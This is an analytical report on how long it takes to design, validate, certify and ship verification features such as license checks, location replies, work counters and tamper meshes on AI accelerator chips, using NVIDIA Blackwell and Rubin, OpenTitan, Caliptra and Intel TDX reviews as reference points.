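Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule. The 2024 edition put the share at 75 percent, against about two-thirds in earlier years.

SemiWiki gives an earlier edition's ranking of the causes of respins. Logic errors came first, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. The logic errors came from design mistakes, specifications that changed and specifications that were wrong from the start. A government that keeps revising its requirements for a verification feature could therefore cause respins.

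Siemens EDA reports that logic errors were still a major cause of failures in 2026, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, safety and security. In Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster argues that the hardest failures increasingly appear where separately checked parts interact. He acknowledges that the survey can't prove this, but verification features do seem exposed to such failures. For example, a signed location reply depends on the network connection, the clock, the firmware and the key store. Each might pass its own tests, but the reply could still come late because a power-saving mode slowed the signing circuit.

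AI tools have not reversed the trend so far, though first-silicon success might have fallen further without them. Siemens EDA reports that 82.8 percent of participants in the same survey said they used AI for design checking beyond trials, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated into their work.

A quick wiring change also counts as a second version, so the 95 percent figure is not the share of chips that suffer a long delay. SemiAnalysis observes that the first version, A0, rarely goes into production. Experienced chipmakers expect at least one correction and leave time for it in the schedule.

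### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation is an example of how one mask change can affect a chip's schedule. The company presented Blackwell in March 2024. In May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that shipments would start in NVIDIA's second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July, and increase in the third.

By August the plan had changed. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* quotes NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that customers had received samples in the second quarter and that the company had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield". The production ramp would begin in the fourth fiscal quarter (November 2024 to January 2025). Huang told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Quartz. In October, he said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that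 the flaw was entirely NVIDIA's fault.

The ramp therefore slipped by about one quarter, consistent with the delay of three months or more in press reports CRN had seen. Fortune (2024) notes that the new date was still in the second half of the year, as NVIDIA had promised earlier, though late in that period.

NVIDIA did not publish which masks it changed. The timing suggests it changed those for the upper layers, since a full respin would normally have taken longer, and press reports at the time also suggested this. Volume shipments followed quickly, with $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the fourth fiscal quarter.

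Rubin's early dates are harder to establish. Shan and colleagues put its tapeout in October 2025, but NVIDIA said in August 2025 that the chips were already at TSMC. The Taiwanese brokerage Fubon reported at the time that a first version had taped out in June and that NVIDIA was planning a second tapeout for late September or October. NVIDIA called the report incorrect and said Rubin was on schedule. If Fubon was right, Rubin took 14 months from first tapeout to first shipments, and the ten-month figure covers only the final version.

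NVIDIA had little room for delay. In September 2025 it and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of systems, with the first due on Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review*. In January 2026 Huang said that Vera Rubin was in "full production", about eight months before customers began to receive it in volume.

NVIDIA correctly forecast the Vera Rubin system's first-quarter sales when shipments began in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists five cloud companies that already had racks running. NVIDIA called the ramp the fastest in its history but did not say how many racks it had shipped.

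| | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public presentation | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Tapeout | Not published | October 2025, perhaps after an earlier one in June |
| Start of volume shipments | November 2024 to January 2025 | Late August 2026 |
| Revenue in first quarter of volume | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Presentation to volume | 8 to 10 months | 17 months |

The last row is not very informative about manufacturing because NVIDIA presented Blackwell a few months before customers received samples, but presented Rubin before either of the reported tapeouts. Estimates of when a feature could ship should therefore start from tapeout, not from the announcement.

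### Adding up the stages

The table below estimates the time from tapeout to the first volume shipments of a 3-nanometer accelerator. It includes three months for engineers to test the first samples and assumes that the factory starts production wafers when those tests begin. If engineers find no fault, those wafers are nearly finished when the tests end. For a metal-layer respin, the table assumes that the factory paused enough of those wafers before adding the layers that change. For a full respin, it assumes that the factory starts production wafers of the corrected version at the same time as the new samples.

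| Stage, in months | No respin | One metal-layer respin | One full respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First wafers | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Packaging and factory test of samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineers' tests on samples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correction and new masks | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Remaining time for production wafers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Packaging and tests of corrected samples | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
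| Packaging and final test for production | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boards, racks and delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **14.5** | **19** |

The metal-layer respin adds 3.5 months, close to Blackwell's delay of about a quarter. Rubin's ten months from the October tapeout is a little shorter than the time in the first column, which is possible if the factory gave its samples priority or the tests went quickly. The Feynman example assumed ten months and no respin. A full respin would move its first shipments from August 2028 to about April 2029.

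## Logic-only features and features that need new parts or processes

The estimate of 11 months from tapeout to shipment assumes that suppliers already know how to make every part of the accelerator. This is true of a logic-only feature, which consists only of ordinary digital circuits. The factory prints it with the same masks and steps as the rest of the die, so it needs no new package, sensor, material or manufacturing step. A work counter, a signed location reply, a license check and a small security processor can all be logic-only.

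Other features need something that the accelerator's manufacturing process or package doesn't provide, such as a tamper-sensing mesh, a clock with backup power, rewritable secure memory, environmental sensors or a security chiplet (a small separate die in the same package). Somebody has to develop the part, show that it will last for years and find a supplier who can deliver it in quantity.

Whether a feature needs only logic or also new parts or processes often depends on its specification. A location reply needs no clock on the chip, because the server measures the delay. A license that expires on a certain date needs a trusted source of time, but one that allows a certain number of operations doesn't. A work counter needs rewritable memory if it has to keep its total through a power cut. It doesn't need that memory if it sends out a signed total every few seconds, but an owner could then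 hide a little work by cutting the power just before each report.

### The size of a license check

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a logic-only license check that spreads thousands of small security blocks among the accelerator's ordinary circuits. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to a license issuer, such as a regulator, that signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so a smuggler would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

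Three choices keep this design logic-only. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the block needs no rewritable memory. The block counts operations instead of days, so it needs no clock. It holds only the regulator's public key, so it has no secret to protect. The random numbers can also come from ordinary gates, connected in a ring whose timing varies unpredictably. One published design uses 70 transistors.

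Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie puts the whole block below 40,000. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent of an NVIDIA H100

On AMD's MI455X, with 320 billion transistors, the share would be about 0.13 percent. These figures don't include the wiring that connects the blocks to the outside. Each block sends out a 128-bit random number per round of licensing, so 10,000 blocks send out 160 kilobytes.

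### Why a small circuit can take a long time

Each block has to control something the accelerator can't work without, and such circuits often have little time to spare in a clock cycle. Petrie suggests placing the blocks where signals have more slack, but acknowledges that thousands of them could complicate the layout. Auditors also have to confirm that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks, because a smuggler could otherwise write software that uses only the unguarded paths. Architects therefore have to allow for the blocks when they draw the floor plan, well before the design freeze.

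Checking takes time because a logic error would be present in all 10,000 copies. A block that wrongly stops could halt a customer's training run. Chipmakers also sell chips with faulty units switched off, so the licensing system has to work when some blocks are missing.

Petrie wants the public key hardwired into the circuit, which prevents anyone from replacing it later. The regulator therefore has to create the matching private key, and arrange to keep it safe, before tapeout. If somebody steals the private key, the chipmaker needs new masks, and the chips already sold remain vulnerable. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage, but hardwiring them would require at least one changed mask per batch.

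The licensing service also has to be running by the time the first samples are ready, because every block starts with an allowance of zero and engineers can't fully test a chip without valid licenses. A special key for testing would avoid this, but anyone who obtained it could unlock the chips. In the estimate without a respin, the first packaged samples are ready five and a half months after tapeout, which leaves little time to build a secure service.

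A work counter needs fewer copies, but it isn't ready to add to a chip either. Ansari rates on-chip counting as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### Whether logic alone is secure enough

If logic-only features can ship sooner, the main reason for a government to wait for features that need new parts or processes is protection against physical attack. Ansari objects that Petrie's blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie argues that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, and that the circuits on a leading-edge chip are finer than most common editing tools can resolve.

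That argument is fairly convincing when the attacker is a smuggler who wants to unlock 10,000 chips at a reasonable cost, but less so when it is a government, which may have its own people in the company that designs the chip. A simple work counter is also easier to attack than Petrie's blocks, because it keeps one total in one place, and a single successful edit could be enough to falsify it. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against physical attack as an open problem. An export-control agency could therefore reasonably start with logic-only features, while a treaty partner has more reason to want sensors as well.

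### Memory, clocks and sensors

Rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power is usually flash. A flash cell stores information as electric charge trapped in an insulated layer. Pushing charge through the insulation takes roughly 10 volts, while the transistors on a 3-nanometer chip run on less than 1 volt. Putting both on one die would require thicker insulation, special high-voltage transistors and extra masks, and some of the added steps could damage the small transistors. For these reasons, factories mostly stopped offering flash on logic chips at around 28 nanometers.

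OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, is replacing flash and fuses with resistive memory in the second generation of its standalone chip so that manufacturers can use more recent processes. Resistive memory stores a bit by changing the resistance of a thin film, which the factory can add among the metal wires. Adding the film still takes extra manufacturing steps, and such memories have generally reached production on processes several generations behind the leading edge.

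A chipmaker can avoid the problem by putting flash in a separate chip on the board. Encryption would stop an attacker from reading or forging the flash's contents, but the attacker could still copy them while a license allowance is high and write them back after the accelerator has used it up. To detect this, the accelerator needs a counter on its own die that can only increase.

Antifuses can hold that number. An antifuse is a tiny connection that a high voltage makes permanently, so each can record one event. One new license a day for five years would use 1,825 of them. The OpenTitan version for embedding in larger chips has 16 kibibytes (131,072 bits) of write-once memory, so daily updates would fit easily. An update every minute over the same five years would need about 2.6 million bits, which is more than it has. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based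 Design* (Petrie, 2024) says that public documentation suggests the H100 already has enough secure memory for licensing.

A clock that keeps time while the machine is off needs a battery and usually a quartz crystal, neither of which fits on the die. Heat ages batteries, and a dead battery can look the same as an attack. A chip that needs the time only while it is running could instead request a signed timestamp from a server whenever it powers on, which would require no new parts.

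Environmental sensors detect unusual voltages, temperatures or flashes of laser light. Factories can often make them with existing manufacturing steps, but they are analog circuits, so engineers have to redesign them for each new process. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a separate block that contains these sensors, the clocks, voltage regulators and random number generators. A cautious chipmaker would first try new sensors on a small test chip, which takes several months but can happen while other engineers are still designing the accelerator.

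### Qualifying a new package

A tamper mesh is a fine wire that winds back and forth across the area it protects. Petrie and Aarne explain that a sensor can measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody cuts or drills through it. A mesh between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well, because a chip such as NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The sensor also needs a battery to keep working while the machine is off. Designers could instead derive the chip's secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This doesn't need a battery, but producing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

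Before a new package goes on sale, its maker has to show that it will survive years of use. JEDEC, an industry body that sets many chip test standards, has a general qualification standard called JESD47. Its typical requirements include the following tests, with no failures allowed.

| Test | Conditions | Duration | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | Powered, chip at 125°C or hotter | 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 77 |
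| Temperature cycling | −55°C to 125°C and back | 700 cycles | 3 lots of 25 |
| Hot storage | Unpowered at 150°C | 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 25 |
| Heat and humidity | Powered at 130°C and 85 percent humidity | 96 hours | 3 lots of 25 |

A thousand-hour test takes six weeks, and 700 temperature cycles take 15 days at two cycles an hour, though most of these tests can run at the same time on different samples. Makers of very large packages often choose a milder temperature range and more cycles, because the die, substrate and lid expand by different amounts and a large package bends more. A mesh adds another material to that stack, and its long, thin wires could crack.

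Hotter tests would be quicker, but too much heat causes failures that would never happen in a data center. Qualification probably takes about four months, including time to build three separate lots, prepare the samples and examine them afterward.

The standard sample sizes may also be too small for a tamper sensor. If 231 samples pass without a failure, the maker can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all units would fail the same test, since 0.99²³¹ is about 0.1. But if the sensor permanently disables the accelerator, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would destroy 10,000 of every million accelerators. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the maker would have to test about 23,000 samples without a false alarm. No chipmaker would risk that many finished accelerators, so engineers would have to test most of the meshes on cheap dummy packages.

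Dummies also let the supplier start before the real chip exists. The final qualification still needs working chips, which arrive five and a half months after tapeout. Production packaging should start at nine months, which leaves three and a half months for a four-month test, so a mesh that passes the first time delays shipment by about two weeks. If it fails and the supplier takes two months to fix the problem and four to repeat the test, the delay grows to six and a half months.

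A logic-only feature adds none of these tests, because the accelerator has to go through its own qualification anyway.

### Waiting for a second supplier

An accelerator can't ship until all its parts arrive, so each new supplier is another possible cause of delay. If the chip and the mesh each have an 80 percent chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, there is a 64 percent chance that both will be on time. At Vera Rubin's recent rate of 72,000 GPUs a month, a three-month delay to the mesh would hold up 216,000 GPUs. The mesh supplier would also have to match that monthly rate, and a backup supplier would have to qualify its own version.

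A chipmaker could design a package that works with or without the mesh. It could then ship on time even if the mesh was late, but the early accelerators wouldn't have the mesh's protection.

A security chiplet also needs its own tapeout and may be made in a different factory. The package needs room for it, and engineers have to check the connection between the dies. But the chiplet can use an older process that offers flash, and the chipmaker may be able to reuse it for several generations of accelerators.

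Petrie also suggests placing some security blocks in the logic layers of high-bandwidth memory stacks, where attackers would have more trouble reaching them. The feature would then depend on the memory makers' schedules too.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects show how long security blocks have taken to develop. Both provide a root of trust, so a location reply or a work counter could use much of what they contain.

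Google started OpenTitan with the nonprofit lowRISC and other partners. According to OpenTitan, the project began in 2018 and was publicly announced in November 2019. The RTL freeze for its first chip, Earl Grey, came in June 2023. OpenTitan lists tapeout in November 2023 and validated chips in February 2024. That gap of about three months is very short even for a small chip on an older process, so the tapeout date may refer to a later step. Production started in February 2025. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chips were on sale in Chromebooks by March 2026, and Google expected to deploy them in its data centers later that year.

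OpenTitan took 43 months to get from its announcement to the RTL freeze of its Earl Grey chip, and another 33 months to reach a product. NVIDIA's Rubin, a far larger chip, took ten months from its reported October tapeout to first shipments, while Earl Grey took 28. Some of the difference is probably due to urgency, since NVIDIA had billions of dollars of orders waiting. OpenTitan's partners were also working out how to develop a commercial security chip in the open, and they run more than 40,000 tests every night.

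Earl Grey is a standalone chip. To adapt it for use inside a larger chip, OpenTitan removed inputs and outputs that the embedded version didn't need and developed new blocks to exchange data with the host chip, control debugging and restrict access to memory.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 as a block for other companies to build into their chips. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* reports that the partners released a 0.5 specification and the first RTL together in October 2022. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025.

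The complete version 2.1 of Caliptra has 1,640,145 logic gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog (Bryankel, 2025). At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.008 percent of the transistors in an H100. Four of the world's largest technology companies still took 16 months to get from version 0.5 to version 1.0.

Caliptra's designers also had to separate the logic from the parts that depend on the manufacturing process. The core is RTL that any chipmaker can use. The memories, fuses and source of random noise sit in a wrapper around it, and each chipmaker has to supply them for its own process.

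The date of the first product with Caliptra is unclear. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, reports widespread adoption in cloud, memory and storage chips but doesn't name any. According to StorageNewsletter's *ScaleFlux Unveils PCIe Gen6 SSD and CXL Memory Controllers* (2026), ScaleFlux planned to send customers samples of a Caliptra 2.0-compliant storage controller in the last quarter of 2026, 18 to 20 months after that version's release.

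| Milestone | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 2019 | October 2022 |
| First specification | No single date published | October 2022 (version 0.5) |
| First finished design | June 2023 | February 2024 (version 1.0) |
| First silicon | Validated chips in February 2024 | No date published |
| Shipment in products | March 2026 | No date published |

A new verification feature doesn't have to repeat all of this work. Caliptra 2.0 includes a small processor for each chipmaker's own firmware, so on a chip that already has this processor, firmware could handle much of a location reply. A work counter would still need new circuits to collect its data.

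The table below gives rough estimates of how much time each feature would add to a new accelerator's schedule if the feature's specification were ready when the architects started work.

| Feature | Physical requirement | Earliest point of entry | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed location reply | Signing logic and a protected key | RTL, before the design freeze | None |
| Work counter with frequent reports | Connections to the arithmetic units | Architecture | None |
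| Small security processor | Digital block, memories, fuses and noise source | Architecture | 0–3 months |
| License blocks across the die | Connections to thousands of essential circuits | Floor plan | 0–6 months |
| Voltage, temperature and light sensors | Analog circuits designed for the process | Architecture, with a test chip | 0–6 months |
| Rewritable secure memory | Flash chip on the board and antifuses on the die | Architecture and board design | 0–3 months |
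| Clock with backup power | Crystal and battery on the board | Board design | 0–4 months |
| Security chiplet | Second die and a changed package | Package design | 0–6 months |
| Tamper mesh in the package | New material, new supplier and a changed package | Package design | 0.5–6.5 months if the mesh is ready by tapeout, otherwise perhaps a year or more |

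## Validation and security review after the first chips return

The estimate of 11 months from tapeout to volume shipment includes three months for engineers to work with the first samples. That is tight even for an ordinary accelerator. A verification feature needs more testing than the rest of the chip because the chip's owner may want the feature to fail.

### From first power-on to approval

Real chips are useful for testing because they run much faster than simulations. Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* that a simulation of a chip's RTL runs about a billion times slower than the chip itself. Starting an operating system takes seconds on the chip and would take years in the simulation. But engineers can watch only about a hundred internal signals at a time on a real chip, while in a simulator they can see them all.

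When the samples arrive, engineers mount one on a special board and try to switch it on. They first disable all the complicated functions, including power management and security, and look for settings that let the chip start reliably. This takes a few days to a week. Turning the functions back on step by step can take several more weeks. A signed location reply depends on secure boot and the root of trust, so engineers may not be able to test it properly until the second month.

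Engineers next run functional tests, using programs that exercise one function at a time and huge numbers of random programs. They also check that the chip works with the software and devices customers will use. Mishra and colleagues say these compatibility checks commonly cover more than a dozen operating systems and over 500 applications, though an accelerator for data centers needs fewer. Other engineers vary the voltage, temperature and clock speed on a sample of chips to find the conditions under which they fail. Before approval, the average defect rate typically has to be below 50 per million. In the last tests, whole trays and racks train and run real models for days, because some faults appear only when many chips exchange data under a heavy load.

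Engineers can't make a new chip for every bug, so they first look for a workaround and then continue testing. Finding the cause takes longer. For POWER8, an IBM server processor with about 5 billion transistors, finding the cause took an average of six days for the most severe bugs and ten for the others. IBM's engineers found half of the bugs in the first three months, which Mishra and colleagues consider a very good result. AMD's MI455X has 64 times as many transistors, although many are in copies of the same circuits. Three months of testing could therefore leave many bugs undiscovered when production starts.

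The maker lists the known defects that remain, usually with a workaround for each. Large processors routinely ship with dozens of known defects. *Path to First Boot and Volume Validation* (Kumar, 2018) shows two rounds of engineering samples and one of qualification samples among the milestones before production. Managers then approve production if engineers are finding fewer and less serious bugs and the chip meets its targets for speed, power and reliability.

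### What ordinary tests miss

A work counter that misses one rare type of operation doesn't cause wrong answers or crashes, so customers won't complain about it as they would about a faulty multiplication circuit. To find the fault, engineers have to run programs with a known number of operations and compare that number with the counter's total. They have to do this for every number format and every way of pausing or restarting a program.

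Engineers also have to try to make the counter fail. In ordinary validation, they assume that the customer wants the chip to work and will follow the manual. But the owner of a chip with a counter may try to defeat the counter by running the chip outside its voltage limits, cutting the power at a critical moment or sending malformed messages. A defect that appears only under these conditions would normally be a low priority, but here it could be the most serious one found.

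Engineers use debugging circuits to read a chip's internal signals and change its settings. These circuits can take up 20 percent or more of the chip's area. Mishra and colleagues warn that they offer an obvious way to reach secret keys, and that attackers have used them in several famous hacks. Makers often leave them in the chips they sell to diagnose faults later. Reviewers of a verification feature have to confirm that the owner can't reopen this access once the maker has locked it.

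A rival government also worries that the chip might contain a hidden function, even if the feature meets its specification. The function could be a command that stops the chip in a crisis or a way for the manufacturer's country to read the owner's data.

### Design review, laboratory tests and attacks

A security review can start while the team is still designing the chip, when a mistake in the RTL takes a few days to fix and doesn't require a respin. In this design review, specialists read the specification, RTL and firmware, list what an attacker might want, and check the defenses on each route to it.

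Independent laboratory testing needs finished chips. The laboratory tests whether the chip's power use or timing reveals its keys, and whether disturbing its voltage or clock can make it skip a check. Its staff usually follow an agreed list of tests. In adversarial testing, a team instead gets a goal, such as producing a valid location reply from a chip in the wrong country, and chooses its own methods. This is closer to what a smuggler would do, but it has no natural end point. If a team finds nothing in two months, the feature may be secure, but a longer test might still have found a flaw.

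To check for hidden functions, a foreign inspector could compile the firmware from its source code and compare its fingerprint with that of the firmware on the chip. The circuits are harder to check. Inspectors would have to choose chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the published layout, which destroys the chips. If a manufacturer had altered 5 percent of the chips, inspectors would need to examine 45 for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip, since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1. Imaging a whole 3-nanometer accelerator this way would be an enormous job, which is another reason to put the feature in a small separate block. But inspectors would still need some assurance about the rest of the chip, because a hidden function could be anywhere on it.

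### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company that runs the computer. TDX is a good comparison for a verification feature because in both cases whoever controls the hardware may be the attacker.

Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reviewed the first version of Intel TDX with Intel's help, using source code that Intel had not yet released. SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX* says the work took nine months. The team identified 81 potential routes of attack and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Intel fixed nine by changing the code and dealt with the tenth by changing a guide for programmers.

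Google's engineers returned in 2025 to examine TDX 1.5, which can move a running protected virtual machine from one computer to another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update added 34,862 lines of code. The report's five authors are all from Google, and two Intel security teams also took part. The work took five months, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

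They found five vulnerabilities, and this time the faulty code was already in customers' machines. The worst one let the operator of a computer read everything in a protected virtual machine, even after that virtual machine had passed attestation, according to CRN. The team also found 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities with new versions of the TDX module, which is firmware, so nobody had to replace a processor.

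Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 together and found several other vulnerabilities. So a single review by a good team, even with the manufacturer's full cooperation, is not enough to show that a feature of this size is secure. Swidowski and colleagues also couldn't review a component that checks the computer's configuration, because its source code wasn't available, and they excluded attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory use. A treaty partner would probably not accept either omission.

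A small license check or location reply has far less code than TDX, so reviewing it might take three to six months. In 2025, Google's team used AI models to search for flaws, and better models should make reading code faster. Attackers can use the same models to find flaws in chips already in use.

### Waiting for a certificate

Government buyers often require a security certificate, and a law on verification features might require one too. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that store keys, encrypt data and sign messages. A private laboratory tests the module and sends a report to a government program, whose reviewers send the laboratory questions before they issue a certificate.

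For years the main delay was the wait for a reviewer. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government wait averaged 728 days in May 2024. In an October 2025 presentation, Lawlor (2025) said the CMVP had about 15 staff and described a plan to cut the queue to six months by the end of that year and eliminate it by mid-2026.

The queue has become much shorter. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel network module that joined in June 2025 waited 250 days for its review to begin, out of 341 days in total. For the security engine of an Amazon data-center card, sec-certs counted 377 days, including 329 days of waiting. On NIST's *Modules In Process List* of November 30, 2026, almost every module still waiting for a reviewer had joined that stage within the previous five weeks. The exceptions were four SK hynix storage products that had been waiting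 since 2025.

Most of the time now goes into the review and the correspondence after it. A cryptographic module for the Go programming language re-entered the process in April 2026, and sec-certs still listed it in the comment stage in mid-November. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected a module submitted in May to receive its certificate by the end of the year, but it was also in the comment stage in late November. A reasonable plan allows six to nine months for the government's part and perhaps another three to six months for the laboratory. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* gives 18 to 30 months for the whole process, but that range probably reflects the old queue.

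Common Criteria is an international framework that can cover a whole product. The maker lists the threats the product should resist, and a laboratory checks whether it does. In the United States, a government body called NIAP then validates the results and issues the certificate, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). Many countries grade the depth of the evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* says most smart cards and hardware security modules are evaluated at EAL4 or above, where evaluators look for vulnerabilities and try to break in.

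A sample plan from the consultancy jtsec for a Common Criteria EAL4 evaluation takes 27 working weeks, including eight at the end for the certification body. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months* offers a faster evaluation. Both companies sell these services, and their schedules leave little time to fix a serious flaw. Nine months to a year is a safer estimate for a new kind of product. A work counter might take longer, because evaluators would first have to agree on which attacks it must resist.

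Certification also has limits. FIPS 140-3 covers how a counter signs its total but not whether the total is right. A Common Criteria certificate covers only the threats that the maker listed. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, US rules sometimes let a maker finish an evaluation with a known vulnerability if it submits a dated plan to fix it. China has not joined the arrangement under which countries recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates, so a treaty that included China would need its own process.

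### Which flaws the maker can repair

How much harm a flaw does depends largely on whether the maker can repair it in chips that customers already own.

| Location of the flaw | Remedy for future chips | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | New firmware | The same firmware, if owners install it |
| Circuit that firmware can adjust or bypass | Firmware workaround, then a respin | Firmware workaround, perhaps with a loss of speed |
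| Circuit that firmware can't affect | Respin | None |
| Permanent boot code | New masks, often for only a few metal layers | Usually none |
| Leak through timing or memory use | Changes to the circuit | Careful programming, sometimes firmware |

Firmware repairs are common. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a 2026 flaw in the firmware behind SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. Google applied the fix to its own servers, and its customers didn't have to do anything. With a verification feature, the chip's owner has to install the fix and may benefit from the flaw.

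Attestation can put pressure on that owner to install the fix. Swidowski and colleagues describe how Intel gives each protected component a security version number and raises the number after a fix. The attestation includes this number, so a verifier can reject chips that still run the old version. This works as long as the attacker hasn't stolen the key that signs the number. Some designs limit the damage from a stolen key by deriving a new signing key for each firmware version from a deeper secret.

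Nobody can update boot code that is part of the chip's wiring. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the permanent boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. Nintendo could protect consoles it had not yet shipped, but not those already sold. If an accelerator with a location feature had a similar flaw, the agency would have to stop trusting replies from every chip of that version and rely on inspections until the chips became obsolete.

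Manufacturers sometimes leave the fix to others. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to a paper on inferring secrets from a protected machine's memory use, refers programmers to Intel's guidelines. In October 2025, other researchers extracted attestation keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these features. That position is defensible for a cloud service but wouldn't be for verifying a treaty.

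### Missed violations and false stops

A rushed feature can pass a violator, and it can stop an honest user's chips. Testing is much better at preventing false stops.

With 1,000 sample chips, the three months in the schedule are too short to confirm that a license check will rarely stop a chip by mistake. If the check wrongly stopped each chip once in 10,000 days on average, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about 1.6 extra interruptions a day. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day, when it trained Llama 3 on that many GPUs, so the license check would add about 20 percent. A rate of once in 100,000 days would add only 2 percent, which most operators could probably tolerate. But to be 90 percent confident that the rate is that low, engineers would need 230,000 chip-days of testing without a false stop, or 230 days with 1,000 chips.

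A bad license file or a bug that appears on a certain date could stop every chip at once, which would be worse than isolated false stops. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that attackers could exploit a mandatory mechanism to disable American chips, including those in hospitals and critical infrastructure. This is a strong argument against rushing a licensing feature, but a weaker one against a location reply, which has no connection to the circuits that could stop the chip. A flaw in the location feature might still reveal where sensitive chips are.

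Missed violations are harder to estimate because they aren't random. A workaround found on one chip may work on every chip of the same design. Violators also won't report a miss, whereas honest users will complain within minutes if their chips stop.

The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, had a security flaw that no ordinary test of call quality would have exposed, because the chip worked well for its users. It encrypted phone calls and attached a data field that let the government recover the key. In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge this field and keep the encryption while locking the government out. The field's checksum was only 16 bits long, so one random forgery in 65,536 would pass. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites the flaw as a warning about unauthorized access, but Blaze's attack blocked the government's authorized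 access instead.

For export controls, false stops are probably worse than missed violations. An agency that misses some smuggled chips is no worse off than it is today, while stopping legitimate customers' chips would drive those customers to other suppliers. For a treaty, a missed violation could be worse than having no feature, because states that believed the counters worked might have reduced their other inspections.

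### Shipping the feature switched off

Chipmakers could reduce the delay by building the circuits into the chip, shipping it with the feature switched off, and activating the feature after the review. Intel has already sold server processors with some accelerators switched off that customers could pay to turn on later. O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally for developing tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

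If a nine-month review starts when the samples arrive, five and a half months after tapeout, it ends three and a half months after volume shipments could have begun. At Vera Rubin's rate of 72,000 GPUs a month, 252,000 GPUs would ship with the circuits before the review ended. If the chipmaker couldn't ship the circuits inactive and activate them after the review, it would have to delay its product, activate an unreviewed feature or leave the feature out.

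But a dormant feature can still have permanent flaws. The boot code, the key storage, the connections to the arithmetic units and the activation switch all have to be right at tapeout, so reviewers should examine these parts first. In the Feynman example, tapeout is in October 2027, so a nine-month review would have to start in January, at the feature's design freeze, and reviewers would be reading code while engineers were writing it. The factory also has to install the secret keys before the chips leave, even if nobody uses the keys for a year. Firmware and the rules for acting on a result can wait.

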